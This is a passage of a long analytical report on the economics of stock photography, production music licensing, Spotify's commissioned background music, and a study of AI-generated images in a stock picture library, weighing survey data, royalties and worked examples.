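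Lost commissions could make the effect larger, because some clients bought a stock picture instead of hiring a photographer. Thomas Wear, commenting on Pickerell's 2019 article, recalled a time when assignment photographers hated stock for taking their jobs. He thought stock's good years were an aberration and that photographers were going back to living on assignments, as they had for most of photography's history. If he is right, the official count may still include stock photographers who lost their income and now work as wedding or product photographers.

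Other changes affected photographers over the same years, and they didn't all affect the same people.

Digital cameras brought more competitors into microstock and other kinds of photography, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of cheap licences.

Photographers lost salaried jobs as newspapers declined. The Bureau expected employment of news photographers at newspapers to fall by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2020. But by its figures, publishers of every kind employed only about 3 per cent of photographers in 2010, or roughly 4,000 people, so even a 30 per cent cut across all of them would have removed fewer than 1,300 jobs.

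Phones let people take pictures they might once have paid for, and in 2025 the Bureau said that phones "may reduce the need for professional photographers". It also described stock libraries as "possibly dampening demand". In the edition with the 2006 figures, it had predicted that the internet would help freelancers sell directly to customers and depend less on stock agencies.

### Steady headcounts and fewer full-time livings

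The household survey includes anyone who did any work in their own business during the survey week, if it was their main job. A wedding photographer who works 50 hours a week and a retired person who sells a few portraits on a Saturday each count as one photographer. If 100 photographers earning $40,000 each were replaced by 130 earning $15,000 each, the headcount would rise by 30 per cent while photographers' total earnings would fall by about half.

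Something like this seems to have happened to part of the occupation. The self-employed made up just over half of photographers in the 2000s and about two thirds by 2025, while payrolls shrank. The Bureau expected the number of self-employed photographers to grow because more amateurs and hobbyists were entering the occupation. Many newcomers also replaced people who had left. The August 2025 projection was for about 12,700 openings a year, or 127,000 over ten years, but only 2,800 more jobs over the same period.

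There is no good count of full-time photographers to compare with this. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers men in full-time salaried photography jobs. It gives 27,000 for 2000, 52,000 for 2024 and 31,000 for 2025. The latest drop is more likely to come from the household survey reaching few photographers, which makes its estimates volatile, than from two in five of these men losing their jobs within a year. The series also excludes self-employed photographers. The loss of full-time livings is therefore well documented for stock photography, where payouts limit how many people can earn a full-time living, but much less certain for photography as a whole.

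Britain has less data on photographers. Its official job statistics group them with audio-visual and broadcasting equipment operators, so they can't show how photographers alone have fared. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) puts the number of professional photographers at about 50,000. Most of the recent British evidence comes from surveys of the association's members.

### What photographers report about AI

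In January 2026, a photographers' trade association with about 3,000 members surveyed them about copyright and generative AI. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reported that 58 per cent of respondents had lost work to generative AI. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work to generative AI* (2026) specifies that this was commissioned work, so the figure measures displacement, though a photographer who lost one small job counts the same as one who lost most of their clients.

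About 600 members, or 20 per cent, replied. Members who had lost work had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about AI. The share of all members who had lost work could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply had lost any, to 92 per cent, if all of them had. Respondents also had to judge why they had lost a job, because clients who stop calling rarely explain.

The earlier surveys do not form a clear trend. The association's figures, reported in 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, show 30 per cent losing commissioned work in September 2024 and an increase "by 21 per cent" over the next five months. That would bring the figure to 36 per cent if the increase is relative, or 51 per cent if it is in percentage points. Yet PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 58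 per cent.

The association estimated the average loss in early 2025 at £14,400 per photographer and the loss to its whole membership at about £43.2 million. The total is £14,400 multiplied by 3,000, so it is accurate only if members who did not answer lost as much on average as those who did. By 2026 the average had risen by 142 per cent, according to PhotoWorkout, which makes it about £35,000.

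The same respondents said that their income had risen by 10 per cent in a year. Both statements can be true if they found other work, raised their prices or counted jobs they had only hoped to win. The £35,000 is an estimate of how much more they would have earned without AI, not a drop from the previous year's income, and it is much harder to know than a change in income.

The association released the results alongside a joint report with other creators' organisations, which Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* describes as part of a campaign for legislation. Hundreds of professionals reported losing commissions, which is still real evidence that some clients now use generated images instead. But the survey can't show what share of all photographers have lost work, or how much.

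A survey by VSCO, which makes photo-editing software, gives a more cheerful impression, mainly because it asked about a different subject, the use of AI. For *Photographers + AI* (2026), VSCO surveyed 401 photographers from outside its own user base, 56 per cent of whom earned at least some income from photography. PetaPixel's *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI* (2026) reported that only 4 per cent of these working photographers had never used AI tools, and that 44 per cent had used them more in 2025 than the year before. The two surveys are compatible, because a photographer could edit wedding pictures faster with AI and also lose a catalogue client to it.

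Checking who answered each survey also helps. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) and verified that they were professionals. The British survey has a similar safeguard because its respondents belong to a trade body, but VSCO counts anyone who earns part of their income from pictures as a working photographer.

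The loss of routine work may hurt new photographers before established ones. In *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients* (PetaPixel, 2026), one photographer said the real threat was the disappearance of "boring, forgettable 'functional' photography". Young photographers learn the trade and find their first clients through these small jobs. If clients generate those pictures instead, fewer people will be able to start a career, but the total number of photographers may not fall noticeably until the older ones retire.

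## Production music: from fees and royalties to subscriptions

A television track can keep earning performance royalties, so a fall in its price hurts a composer less than a fall in picture prices hurts a photographer. Online video weakened this protection because video makers wanted music they could not be charged for again.

### A fee first and royalties later

A finished track carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. *Discovery, Netflix and Epidemic Sound in the spotlight* (Cooke, 2019) reports that libraries usually acquired the recording and the right to copy the composition into films and programmes, while composers kept the performing right, which generates performance royalties.

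Most composers outside the United States assign their performing rights to a rights society when they join, so they have none left to sell. American societies take only non-exclusive rights, so a composer who belongs to ASCAP, one of the main societies, can still sell a library or a television channel all future royalties from a track.

Royalties could be worth far more than fees. Lindahl (2019), reporting for IndieWire, gave a campaign group's example of a successful television composer who earned $500,000 in upfront fees over ten years, $1.2 million in American royalties and $280,000 in foreign ones, so royalties made up about three quarters of the total. That example concerns music written for particular programmes, but some libraries depended on royalties even more heavily. Composers in the forum thread *Discovery going way of Scripps?* discussed libraries that charged producers nothing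 upfront and relied on broadcast royalties.

### Marketplaces and subscriptions

This arrangement suited broadcasters, who already paid the societies an annual fee, but it was awkward for people posting videos from home. A traditional library could sell them the right to copy a track into a video, but it did not own the performing right, so it could not promise that nobody else would ask for money. Cooke notes that online creators found licensing very confusing and generally wanted one licence that covered everything.

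Online marketplaces made buying music simpler. AudioJungle, owned by the Australian company Envato, sold composers' tracks one at a time. Its home page, *Royalty free music and audio tracks from $1*, listed 540,530 tracks and sound effects in June 2017. Customers with larger audiences still needed a different licence. AudioJungle's *Music Licenses* lists five, including one for most web videos and separate ones for broadcasts to audiences of one million and ten million.

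Pond5, a marketplace for video clips and music that Shutterstock bought in 2022, pays composers 30 per cent of each sale, according to Pond5's *Sell Your Media*. An undated entry in The Music Industry Toolkit gives 35 per cent, so the rate may have fallen. Composers can also earn royalties. If they want, Pond5 registers their tracks with rights societies, which pay them for any use in broadcast film, television and advertising.

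Subscriptions changed the price much more. Epidemic Sound, founded in Stockholm in 2009, lets customers use its whole library for a monthly fee, and Artlist, an Israeli rival, sells a similar subscription. In AudioMicro's *Music License Summary*, the standard price of a single track is $34.95. Someone who posted a video every week and bought a new track each time would spend about $1,817 a year. Epidemic Sound's cheapest plan costs $119.88 a year, according to LesFM (2026), a competing music seller. For the same weekly videos, that is $2.31 a track, close to the $2.23 that Shutterstock earned per picture in 2012.

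| Seller | What the customer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional British library, 2026 | One track in an independently made television programme | £70 |
| AudioJungle, 2017 | One track or sound effect | From $1 |
| AudioMicro | One track, standard licence | $34.95 |
| AudioMicro | One track in a television or radio advertisement | $134.95 to $284.95 |
| PremiumBeat | One track for television, films or games | $999 |
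| Epidemic Sound, 2024 | Whole library, personal plan | €11 a month |
| Epidemic Sound, 2024 | Whole library, commercial plan | €25 a month |
| Epidemic Sound, 2026 | Whole library, three plans | $9.99 to $29.99 a month |
| YouTube | Some tracks in its Creator Music library | Free |

PremiumBeat's $999 *Business License* covers television in up to five territories and films with budgets of up to $5 million. Google lets YouTube creators use some tracks for free and others for a fee or a share of the video's revenue. Many video makers now don't go to a music library at all. Berklee (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors about where they found music for videos. The most common answers were sounds saved from TikTok and Instagram (45.5 per cent), the YouTube Audio Library (41.4 per cent) and the library inside an editing app (34.6 per cent).

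Subscriptions took customers from the marketplaces as well as from traditional libraries. When Envato added music to its own subscription, Envato Elements, it told composers in *Audio is Coming to Elements* that this would bring extra income from "a different type of customer". Picture agencies had said much the same about iStockphoto. Daniel Warneke, who sold music on AudioJungle, expected advertising agencies to stop buying single tracks once they saw how much they could save. In 2019 Envato's co-founder Collis Ta'eed confirmed that marketplace sales were falling and attributed this to the industry's move to other business models, according to WP Tavern's *Envato passes 1 billion in community earnings*.

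Envato then stopped sharing some of the fees of inactive subscribers among its contributors, a change it announced in *Important changes to Elements Content Bonus*. By then the subscription service had over 10 million items of all kinds. In *Elements, Marketplace and the future of Envato*, a composer who had sold on AudioJungle since 2017 called the marketplace "slowly dying". Envato closed applications from new contributors and said it did not plan to reopen them for audio in 2026. Another music marketplace, Songtradr, announced that it would close on 1 September 2026.

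### What Epidemic Sound pays composers

Two of Epidemic Sound's founders, Peer Åström and David Stenmarck, were successful pop songwriters whose friends worked in coffee shops and bars to support their music. They proposed buying tracks outright from musicians for a fixed fee each. Epidemic Sound's *Make a living in music* lists the fee in early 2026 as $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the track's complexity, customer demand and the musician's role and skills. In 2022 it was $1,200 to $6,000, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Epidemic Sound has courted controversy over its ‘buy-out deals’*.

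Suppose a composer sells the company a track for $3,000. The company pays the fee before releasing the track and does not deduct it from later earnings, though co-writers share the fee. The company then owns all the financial rights. If a subscriber uses the track in a video that ten million people watch, the composer gets nothing for the views. If the track earns $1,000 on Spotify, where some of the company's background music appears under pseudonyms, the composer gets $500. The composer keeps receiving half of these earnings even after they stop working for the company.

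Composers also share an annual bonus, worth about $4.2 million in 2026, based on how often subscribers download their tracks. Videos with the company's music get more than 3 billion views a day on YouTube and TikTok, so the bonus comes to just under $4 per million views. Music Business Worldwide calculated about $11 per million for 2023, but it treated the annual bonus as a quarterly payment.

Composers must leave their rights society before they can work for Epidemic Sound. The company's *Frequently asked questions* explains that its licence depends on being the sole owner of a track's financial rights, which is impossible if a society already holds some of them. Composers may sell other music elsewhere, but Epidemic Sound collects royalties only on tracks it owns, so no society collects for them when a radio station plays one of their other songs. The company works only with musicians in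 Sweden, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Puerto Rico and Nigeria, because some other countries restrict the transfer of copyright or make society membership compulsory.

At the Danish rates described earlier, a society member with half the rights in a track would need about 45 minutes of mid-evening airtime on the channel DR1 to earn as much as Epidemic Sound's $2,000 minimum fee. The theme of a daily programme could pass 45 minutes within months, but most tracks would never reach that.

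Epidemic Sound says its artists earn more than $60,000 a year on average and its top earners make over $200,000. Its accounts suggest few people earn this much. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts music purchases for the year at SEK 111 million, while the catalogue grew from just over 50,000 tracks to just over 55,000. If the company bought about 5,000 tracks, it paid roughly $2,300 for each, near the bottom of its fee range. A composer working alone would have to sell it a track every two weeks to earn $60,000 from fees.

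Artists also receive streaming royalties and bonuses on top of the fees, but the total still limits how many people the company can support. Its cost of sales, which presumably includes these payments, was SEK 286 million. If all of that had gone to artists along with the SEK 111 million, they would have received about $40 million, enough to pay $60,000 each to fewer than 700 people. That total would have been 22 per cent of the company's net sales, compared with the 28 per cent of revenue that Shutterstock paid contributors before its 2020 pay change. By contrast, the Swedish rights society Stim paid 78,134 members in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*, though many of those payments were probably small.

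The European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, which represents songwriters' groups across the continent, condemned Epidemic Sound in December 2019, objecting to musicians giving up all their economic rights forever and to programmes crediting the company instead of the composer. Oscar Höglund, then the chief executive, replied that the alliance came from the traditional part of an industry his company was disrupting. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that many freelance journalists and graphic designers also sell all their rights for a flat fee.

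Both sides have a point, because the deal suits some composers much better than others. A composer with no other music to protect gets a dependable fee for each track, and the minimum has risen by two thirds since 2022. But the company accepts less than 1 per cent of the thousands of musicians who apply each year, and in 2026 it was not taking applications. A library that pays upfront loses money on every track that nobody uses, so it has a reason to keep its catalogue small. AudioJungle paid only when a track sold, so it could accept hundreds of thousands of them.

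### The Discovery dispute

In December 2019 the American television company Discovery Networks tried to bring full buyouts to ordinary broadcasting. It told composers for channels including the Discovery Channel, Animal Planet, HGTV and Food Network that from 2020 they must give up performance royalties on American broadcasts, including for programmes they had already scored. Lindahl reported that composers would keep their upfront fees and foreign royalties. Lindahl also reported a claim by Your Music Your Future, the group campaigning against the plan, that Discovery planned to remove the music of anyone who refused from its existing shows.

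Applying the change to old programmes was especially harsh. Cooke explains that composers often accept a modest fee on a low-budget show because they will earn more if channels repeat it for years. Composers who had agreed to this would have lost the repeat income they were still waiting for.

*ASCAP and Ivors Academy respond to new Discovery composer agreements* (Malt, 2019) reported objections from the American society and the British songwriters' body. The Recording Academy's *Discovery Networks Deliver Devastating Blow* repeated an early estimate that composers would lose 80 to 90 per cent of their income. In the campaign's own example, a composer without American royalties would have kept $780,000 of $1.98 million over ten years, a loss of 61 per cent. A composer whose shows ran constantly in America and sold poorly abroad could lose 90 per cent, but that can't have been typical if the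 campaign's example was.

On 23 January 2020 the Society of Composers & Lyricists and eight other organisations wrote to Discovery's chief executive, David Zaslav, that upfront fees were "at historic lows" and that royalties now made up most of a composer's income (Irwin 2020, *Discovery Policy on Performance Royalties*). Discovery replied the same day that it intended to return to the traditional model. The Production Music Association announced that the company's American channels would carry on as before, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Victory for composers as Discovery Networks U-turns on rights buyout plan*. By then the campaign had more than 11,000 supporters.

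The victory may have been incomplete. The society said it would keep talking to Discovery to make sure the decision covered every delivery platform, not only television channels. A contributor to the forum thread *Discovery Networks Corners Composers in Music Royalties Battle* (2019), who admitted to not being an expert, wrote that Scripps, the former owner of HGTV and Food Network, had bought music without performance royalties for years. Netflix's standard contract also paid composers a single fee, but the company said the terms were negotiable.

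Composers were well placed to resist because the libraries lost money too. Libraries that gave tracks to producers for free needed the royalties as much as composers did, and the Production Music Association represents libraries as well as composers. A few months later, photographers protested against Shutterstock's new pay rates, but they were opposing the library that sold their pictures, and it kept the rates.

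### Market size, incomes and jobs

The Production Music Association first estimated the size of its industry in 2017. It put annual revenue at no less than $500 million in the United States and well over $1 billion worldwide, with tens of thousands of jobs (NewscastStudio, *Production music now a billion dollar industry*, 2017). The association is a trade body that benefits from a high estimate. It had published no earlier figure, so it is unclear from this estimate whether revenue grew or shrank as marketplaces and subscriptions spread.

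Production music made up over 46 per cent of the music on key American networks, according to the Production Music Association, which cites a study by BMAT, a company that identifies music in broadcasts. That figure is a poor guide to payment, because producers got some of the music free.

Epidemic Sound's accounts give the clearest view of subscriptions. Revenue rose by 29 per cent to $181.6 million in 2024 (Music Business Worldwide, *Epidemic Sound’s revenues jumped 29% to $181.6m in 2024*). It fell by 5 per cent in 2025, although Epidemic Group (2026) says it would have grown by 3 per cent at constant exchange rates. Part of the weakness came from a change in how YouTube shares out money from videos that use unlicensed music. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by 10 per cent before currency effects. These figures include streaming income, so they cover more than what video makers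 spend on music.

Epidemic Sound's catalogue grew by about a tenth in 2025. AudioJungle's had 540,530 tracks and sounds in 2017 and grew to "close to a million", a figure from StudioBinder's *Royalty free music for commercial use*. That figure is undated, so a yearly growth rate can't be calculated.

Incomes are harder to trace than revenue. Lindahl's ten-year example describes one successful composer, and Epidemic Sound's average covers people the company selected, so neither represents the many who upload tracks to several libraries and hope for sales. Employment figures don't help either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts composers together with music directors and does not separate those who write for libraries. The association's "tens of thousands of jobs" is a rounded estimate that doesn't show change over time.

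The remaining evidence is testimony from composers. In the trade forum thread *Is composing library / production music still a profitable path going into 2026?*, Monkeyman99 put that question to other composers. Art Munson, a site administrator, had once licensed tracks every week but now licensed almost none. Mark Petrie thought that subscription sites had mostly eliminated low-end payments, but that composers who could get into the best libraries still had good reason to continue. LAwriter said that royalties per broadcast had been falling for a decade or more, and MichaelL said that an oversupply of tracks was already reducing returns before AI arrived.

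People whose income has collapsed may be more likely to join such a discussion, so it can't show how common these losses are. It does suggest that subscriptions and oversupply hurt composers before AI music tools did. One composer examined his 2025 sales across several libraries and streaming services and found that most of his income now came from subscriptions and streaming, and that he received very few upfront payments.

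### Did broadcast royalties protect composers?

Royalties gave television composers a source of income that stock photographers lacked. The amount a broadcaster pays a rights society does not depend on the price of a track, so it can hold steady while synchronisation fees collapse. GEMA, the German society, took in €168.2 million from television in 2025, compared with €169.0 million in 2024. Getty's revenue from creative pictures more than halved in the nine years to 2015. The comparison is weak, because it sets one stable year against a nine-year decline and the German figures cover all music on television, but the difference is consistent with how composers and photographers are paid.

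But this protection also pushed down upfront fees for everyone, because libraries could give tracks to television producers for free and expect royalties later. Composers whose music was rarely broadcast were worse off than under the older model, which paid them half of the synchronisation fee whether or not a channel repeated the programme. Royalties also do little to limit oversupply, since a channel's annual fee is divided among all the music it plays, however much that is.

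Photographers do get some collective payments. Copyswede (2026), which licenses television and other audiovisual work in Sweden, reports total collections of SEK 503 million and lists visual artists among those entitled to a share, along with musicians, actors and scriptwriters. CISAC (2025), the international federation of rights societies, also includes visual arts in the record €13.97 billion that its members collected in 2024. A photographer whose work appears in a television programme may therefore receive some of this money. But most stock pictures sell for uses like a café's website, where the café owner pays the library once.

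Composers who sell mainly for online video are in nearly the same position as stock photographers. Pond5 pays composers 30 per cent of each sale, which is within the range that Shutterstock pays photographers, and a track earns broadcast royalties only if it airs on television or radio. Epidemic Sound's composers cannot collect those royalties.

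## Spotify's commissioned background music

Epidemic Sound's composers still get half of what their tracks earn on streaming services. Some of this background music has earned a great deal on Spotify, the largest of those services, because Spotify placed it on playlists with millions of followers. In December 2024 Harper's Magazine published an extract from the journalist Liz Pelly's book *Mood Machine* (2025), in which she reported that Spotify ran a programme that favoured tracks it could stream for lower royalties.

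### Perfect Fit Content

Spotify called these tracks Perfect Fit Content, or PFC. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) dates the programme to 2017 and says the tracks were most common on lo-fi hip-hop, jazz, ambient and classical playlists. The suppliers Pelly identified included Epidemic Sound, the Swedish label Firefly Entertainment, Hush Hush, Catfarm Music, Queenstreet Content and Industria Works. According to a podcast from the Californian broadcaster KQED, Spotify made deals with companies that already commissioned cheap stock music, paying them a lower royalty and giving their tracks priority on playlists for activities such as studying or relaxing.

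Playlist editors learned of the programme gradually. In *Spotify Employees Say It's Promoting Fake Artists to Reduce Royalty Payments*, Al-Sibai reports that a former employee remembered a new column on the editors' screens for "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". Managers first sent editors links to the tracks and said there was no pressure to use them, then pushed harder. Many editors disliked the programme, and Spotify brought in new ones who didn't object to it.

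By 2023 the team in charge oversaw several hundred playlists, more than 150 of which consisted almost entirely of PFC. One of these, Deep Focus, had over 4.5 million subscribers. According to KQED's podcast, "hundreds" of playlists were over 90 per cent PFC, but that may mistakenly be the number the team oversaw.

Many composers got only a fee. A jazz musician told Pelly that one supplier offered a few hundred dollars a track and kept the master rights (the rights in the recording). He listened to existing playlists, wrote similar pieces and recorded several in a session with other players. The work seemed like easy money until some of the tracks, released under invented names, drew millions of streams. In *Spotify Gives 49 Different Names to the Same Song*, Gioia quotes an anonymous insider who said other suppliers paid a small advance and a reduced royalty. The insider also said that every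 streaming service did this and that Spotify just got more of the blame.

How much Spotify saved depends on how it pays for music. Berklee Online's *Spotify Controversy Shows the Growing Debate Over Misinformation and Music Royalties* explains that Spotify divides each country's monthly royalty pool among rights holders according to their share of the streams. Suppose the pool is $400,000 and listeners play 100 million tracks, so each stream is worth 0.4 cents. Suppose Spotify's editors then replace tracks that account for 10 million of those streams with commissioned ones, for which Spotify pays half the usual rate.

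| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians on the 90 million other streams | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Musicians whose tracks the editors removed | $40,000 | $0 |
| Suppliers of commissioned tracks | $0 | $20,000 |
| Spotify's saving | $0 | $20,000 |

The real discount is confidential, and the table assumes that Spotify keeps the saving, as the phrase "improved margins" suggests. The musicians who lost their places would be $40,000 worse off even if the suppliers had charged the full rate. The discount determines how Spotify and the suppliers divide that money, and it gives Spotify a reason to make the switch.

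### How well the account holds up

Music Business Worldwide reported an earlier version of the story in 2016, when it said Spotify was paying musicians flat fees for tracks released under made-up names. *Spotify denies creating 'fake artists' for its playlists*, in The Independent, reported that in 2017 the company called the claim that it created fake artists "categorically untrue, full stop". Spotify said that it owned no rights, licensed all its music and paid the rights holders. The analyst Mark Mulligan pointed out that Spotify could still be commissioning other companies to make the tracks. Pelly's account is compatible with most of the denial, because she describes suppliers that owned the recordings and were paid by Spotify at a lower rate.

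When Harper's asked about PFC, Spotify denied trying to increase the share of such music and said that tracking it was the kind of data-gathering any company does. Its managers had told staff that listeners wanted this music.

Oscar Höglund of Epidemic Sound denied, in an interview with Herstand for *Epidemic Sound Removes Rights and Royalties From the Equation*, that the company had accepted lower rates in exchange for better placement. He said Spotify put only a fraction of the company's releases on playlists, but he would not disclose the rates. Herstand replied that composers' royalty statements showed much lower rates than they would get through an ordinary distributor, even allowing for the company's half. Höglund pointed to the fees that rights societies, publishers and other intermediaries deduct elsewhere. Those fees affect what a composer receives, but they don't explain why Spotify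 would pay his company less.

The most persuasive support for Pelly comes from a former employee who spent a decade at Spotify and disliked her book. In *You choose the mood you seek* (2025), this critic confirms "the secret preferential treatment of particular lower-royalty background music" and recalls arguing against it inside the company. The critic also complains that Pelly seems to have interviewed only people who already agreed with her, and says that removing PFC or a similar promotional scheme wouldn't solve much because neither did enough practical damage.

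The claim that Spotify favoured these tracks is therefore well supported, but the harm to other musicians is harder to measure. Höglund guessed that background music made up about 2 per cent of the music industry and was growing. If that is roughly right, most musicians lost very little, but an ambient pianist who relied on a few of these playlists could have lost most of their streaming income.

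### Johan Röhr's 656 names

The clearest evidence of who gained comes from the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter. In 2022 it obtained a list of 830 artist names linked to Firefly Entertainment and found at least 495 of them on Spotify's own playlists. About 20 people were behind more than 500 names.

In March 2024 the newspaper identified Johan Röhr, a Swedish musician who had conducted on pop stars' tours and in television productions, as the composer behind at least 656 artist names on Spotify. He had released more than 2,700 songs under those names, and listeners had streamed them about 15 billion times, according to Music Business Worldwide's summary of the findings, *This ‘secret’ composer is behind 650 fake artists on Spotify*. By the newspaper's count, that made him one of the 100 most streamed artists in Spotify's history, ahead of Michael Jackson and Metallica.

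Johansson (2023) reports in *Revenue Distribution From Music Streaming* that all Swedish artists with more than a million Spotify streams had 267.8 billion streams between them. Röhr's total was equivalent to about 6 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because the newspaper's count came later and Johansson's total may already include some of Röhr's aliases.

Röhr's songs were on at least 144 of Spotify's official playlists. Those playlists had more than 62 million followers in total, counting a person once for each playlist they followed. He had made more than a fifth of the tracks on eleven of the playlists, and 41 of the 270 songs on Stress Relief, which had 1.45 million followers.

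His private company took in SEK 32.7 million (about $3.1 million) in 2022, all from royalties. The accounts do not separate streaming from his other work, which includes some well-known Swedish songs. But the newspaper noted that the company's income had risen sharply only in recent years, as this kind of music spread on Spotify.

Röhr declined an interview and referred the newspaper to his label, Overtone Studios, which Epidemic Sound owns. The label's chief executive confirmed the pseudonyms, called Röhr a "pioneer in the mood music genre" and said the label had greatly reduced the number of artist names still releasing music. Spotify's spokesperson said the company did not stop anyone from using pseudonyms, and that this music was mainly in its Focus section, which limited competition with traditional popular genres. That would not help musicians who already made quiet instrumental music,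 because their listeners use the same section.

Höglund said versatile composers had asked for all the names. A composer who put a polka and an R&B track on the same profile could confuse listeners. That could explain five or ten names for one composer, but Röhr averaged only four songs per name. A listener looking through Stress Relief would have had no easy way to tell that one man had made 15 per cent of it.

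The anonymity also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the music on these playlists comes from the same few composers. Smithee (2025), in *Ghost Artists and the Rise of Perfect Fit Content on Streaming*, checked 100 tracks from the Spotify playlist Peaceful Retreat and found 85 by artists with no biography, links or media presence outside streaming services. Only five tracks could be traced to real people who took credit for them. The other 95 could come from five composers or 90, and some might be AI-generated.

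### How a mood playlist chooses its composers

Spotify began as a search tool for people who knew what they wanted to hear. In *The Perfect Playlist Problem*, Pelly told Hagood that research Spotify commissioned around 2012 found most users wanted something to put on and leave running. Spotify then redesigned its home page around moods and everyday moments, and in 2013 it bought Tunigo, a company that made themed playlists.

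A café owner searching a stock library compares several pictures and pays for one, though the library decides which appear first. Someone who plays Spotify's Deep Focus playlist chooses only the playlist, and Spotify chooses the tracks. Listeners can still skip tracks, and according to KQED, Spotify's editors often tried tracks on small playlists and moved those with low skip rates to bigger ones. But a piano piece playing in the background only has to avoid annoying people. Thousands of pieces can do that, so Spotify can choose the cheaper ones without losing listeners.

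Gioia's *The Fake Artists Problem Is Much Worse Than You Realize* compares PFC to payola, the practice of record companies paying radio stations to play their songs. With PFC, the payment took the form of a discount. Spotify also offers a public version of this exchange, Discovery Mode, in which musicians accept a 30 per cent cut in royalties for extra promotion by its algorithms. The biggest difference from PFC is that musicians know Discovery Mode exists and can decide whether to join.

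Playlist placement can turn many small incomes into one larger one. In the invented example, suppose 500 musicians had shared the $40,000 that the editors took away, at $80 each. If the editors replaced all the musicians' tracks with 20 tracks by one composer who received half the supplier's royalties, that composer would make $10,000. The $80 that each musician lost would be too little to live on, which is one reason the change might not appear in employment figures.

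Under a buyout at $300 a track, the same composer would make $6,000, and the supplier would keep the other $14,000. If the tracks then became three times as popular, the supplier's royalties would rise to $60,000 and the composer would still have $6,000. Income would be just as concentrated, but in the company that owned the recordings. Röhr and the jazz musician Pelly interviewed both made background music that drew millions of streams, but the jazz musician got a few hundred dollars a track while Röhr's company earned millions in royalties. That difference may have depended as much on their contracts as on their music.

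Composers did not need to be famous to benefit. Figge Boström, a Swedish musician who co-wrote Norway's 2012 Eurovision entry, "Stay", runs a company called Catfish Music Group. Smithee found that rights societies' records credited Boström as writer and producer of the tracks by all but one of the company's listed artists. Each of the aliases has at least one song with more Spotify plays than "Stay", which came last in the Eurovision final and has more than five million.

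Because the same person wrote both, a difference in talent is unlikely to explain the gap. Placement on playlists probably explains much of it, though people also leave background music running for hours, which they rarely do with a Eurovision song. Röhr's success came from having many songs in circulation. His 2,700 songs averaged about 5.6 million streams each, well below the 14 million for "Melancholia II" by the established ambient composer William Basinski.

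Some listeners do care about this music for its own sake. Fans of "Tallis One", which Boström released as Samuel Lindon, have posted piano tutorials and their own performances of it. The composers were skilled professionals, and more people would presumably have skipped poor tracks. But many other skilled composers could have filled the same places, so skill doesn't explain why so much of the money went to so few.

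It also leaves even the most successful composers in a weak position. A singer who falls out with Spotify can take some fans to another service, but few people would go looking for any of Röhr's 656 artist names. If Spotify replaced his tracks with cheaper ones, including AI-generated ones, most listeners would probably keep the playlist on.

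## AI-generated images in a stock marketplace

Buyers in a stock library choose each item themselves, unlike listeners to a mood playlist. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg, a marketing professor at Stanford, and H. Tai Lam of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied what happened when one of the largest picture libraries began accepting AI-generated images.

The library offered almost half a billion pictures and videos. Buyers paid by subscription, every image cost the same, and the artist received 33 per cent of the price. In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label the images, and the library could close the account of anyone who lied. Mainly because of copyright, it kept AI images out of its editorial section, which included pictures of real brands.

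Goldberg and Lam do not name the library, but its royalty, December 2022 rules and image generator all match Adobe Stock's.

### What cheap pictures could do to a market

The library did not lower its prices when AI made pictures cheaper to produce, so Goldberg and Lam built a simple model of what else could change. In the model, each seller chooses to make a picture by traditional means, make one with AI or stay out of the market. Which method is cheaper varies by seller. Buyers decide whether the library is worth searching, and a larger selection attracts more of them. Each buyer who searches looks at one picture at random and buys it if they like it.

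In the simulation, buyers like a quarter of the traditional pictures. Suppose the library has 100 traditional pictures and 200 buyers, who make 50 purchases, or one for every two pictures. Sellers of AI images then add 120 pictures, 20 traditional pictures disappear, and the wider choice brings in 300 buyers.

If buyers like AI pictures as much as traditional ones, total sales rise by half to 75, but average sales per picture fall from 0.5 to 0.375. The 80 remaining traditional pictures get 30 sales, 40 per cent fewer than traditional pictures got before.

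If buyers like only one AI picture in ten, 300 buyers make 48 purchases, and some of those buyers would probably stop coming. If they like half of the AI pictures, sales per picture rise to 0.6. Goldberg and Lam expected nearly all the traditional sellers to eventually leave such a market, because AI would be cheaper and more popular.

### How the authors measured the effect of AI

The data cover 3.28 million images by 62,124 artists, collected from 1,841 narrow searches, such as "road rage" and "tennis ball", over 32 months ending around the middle of 2024. Of these searches, 395 formed the comparison group. They were for brands such as Starbucks and Chanel, where the library did not allow AI images.

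The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed. Suppose artists' monthly uploads for a typical ordinary search rise from 40 pictures to 60, or 50 per cent. Over the same period, uploads for a typical brand search rise from 40 to 44, or 10 per cent. AI cannot have caused the brand increase, so something else probably raised uploads across the library. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 gives 1.36, so AI raised uploads for ordinary searches by about 36 per cent.

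This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. They did move together in the year before the announcement, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it for later months. But before the policy, 82 per cent of new brand pictures sold, compared with 24 per cent of new pictures in other searches. If companies cut their advertising, they might buy fewer pictures of tennis balls while news sites kept buying pictures of Starbucks. Stock Performer noted in 2023 that large companies were reducing their advertising budgets, so this may explain some of the lost sales that Goldberg and Lam attribute to AI.

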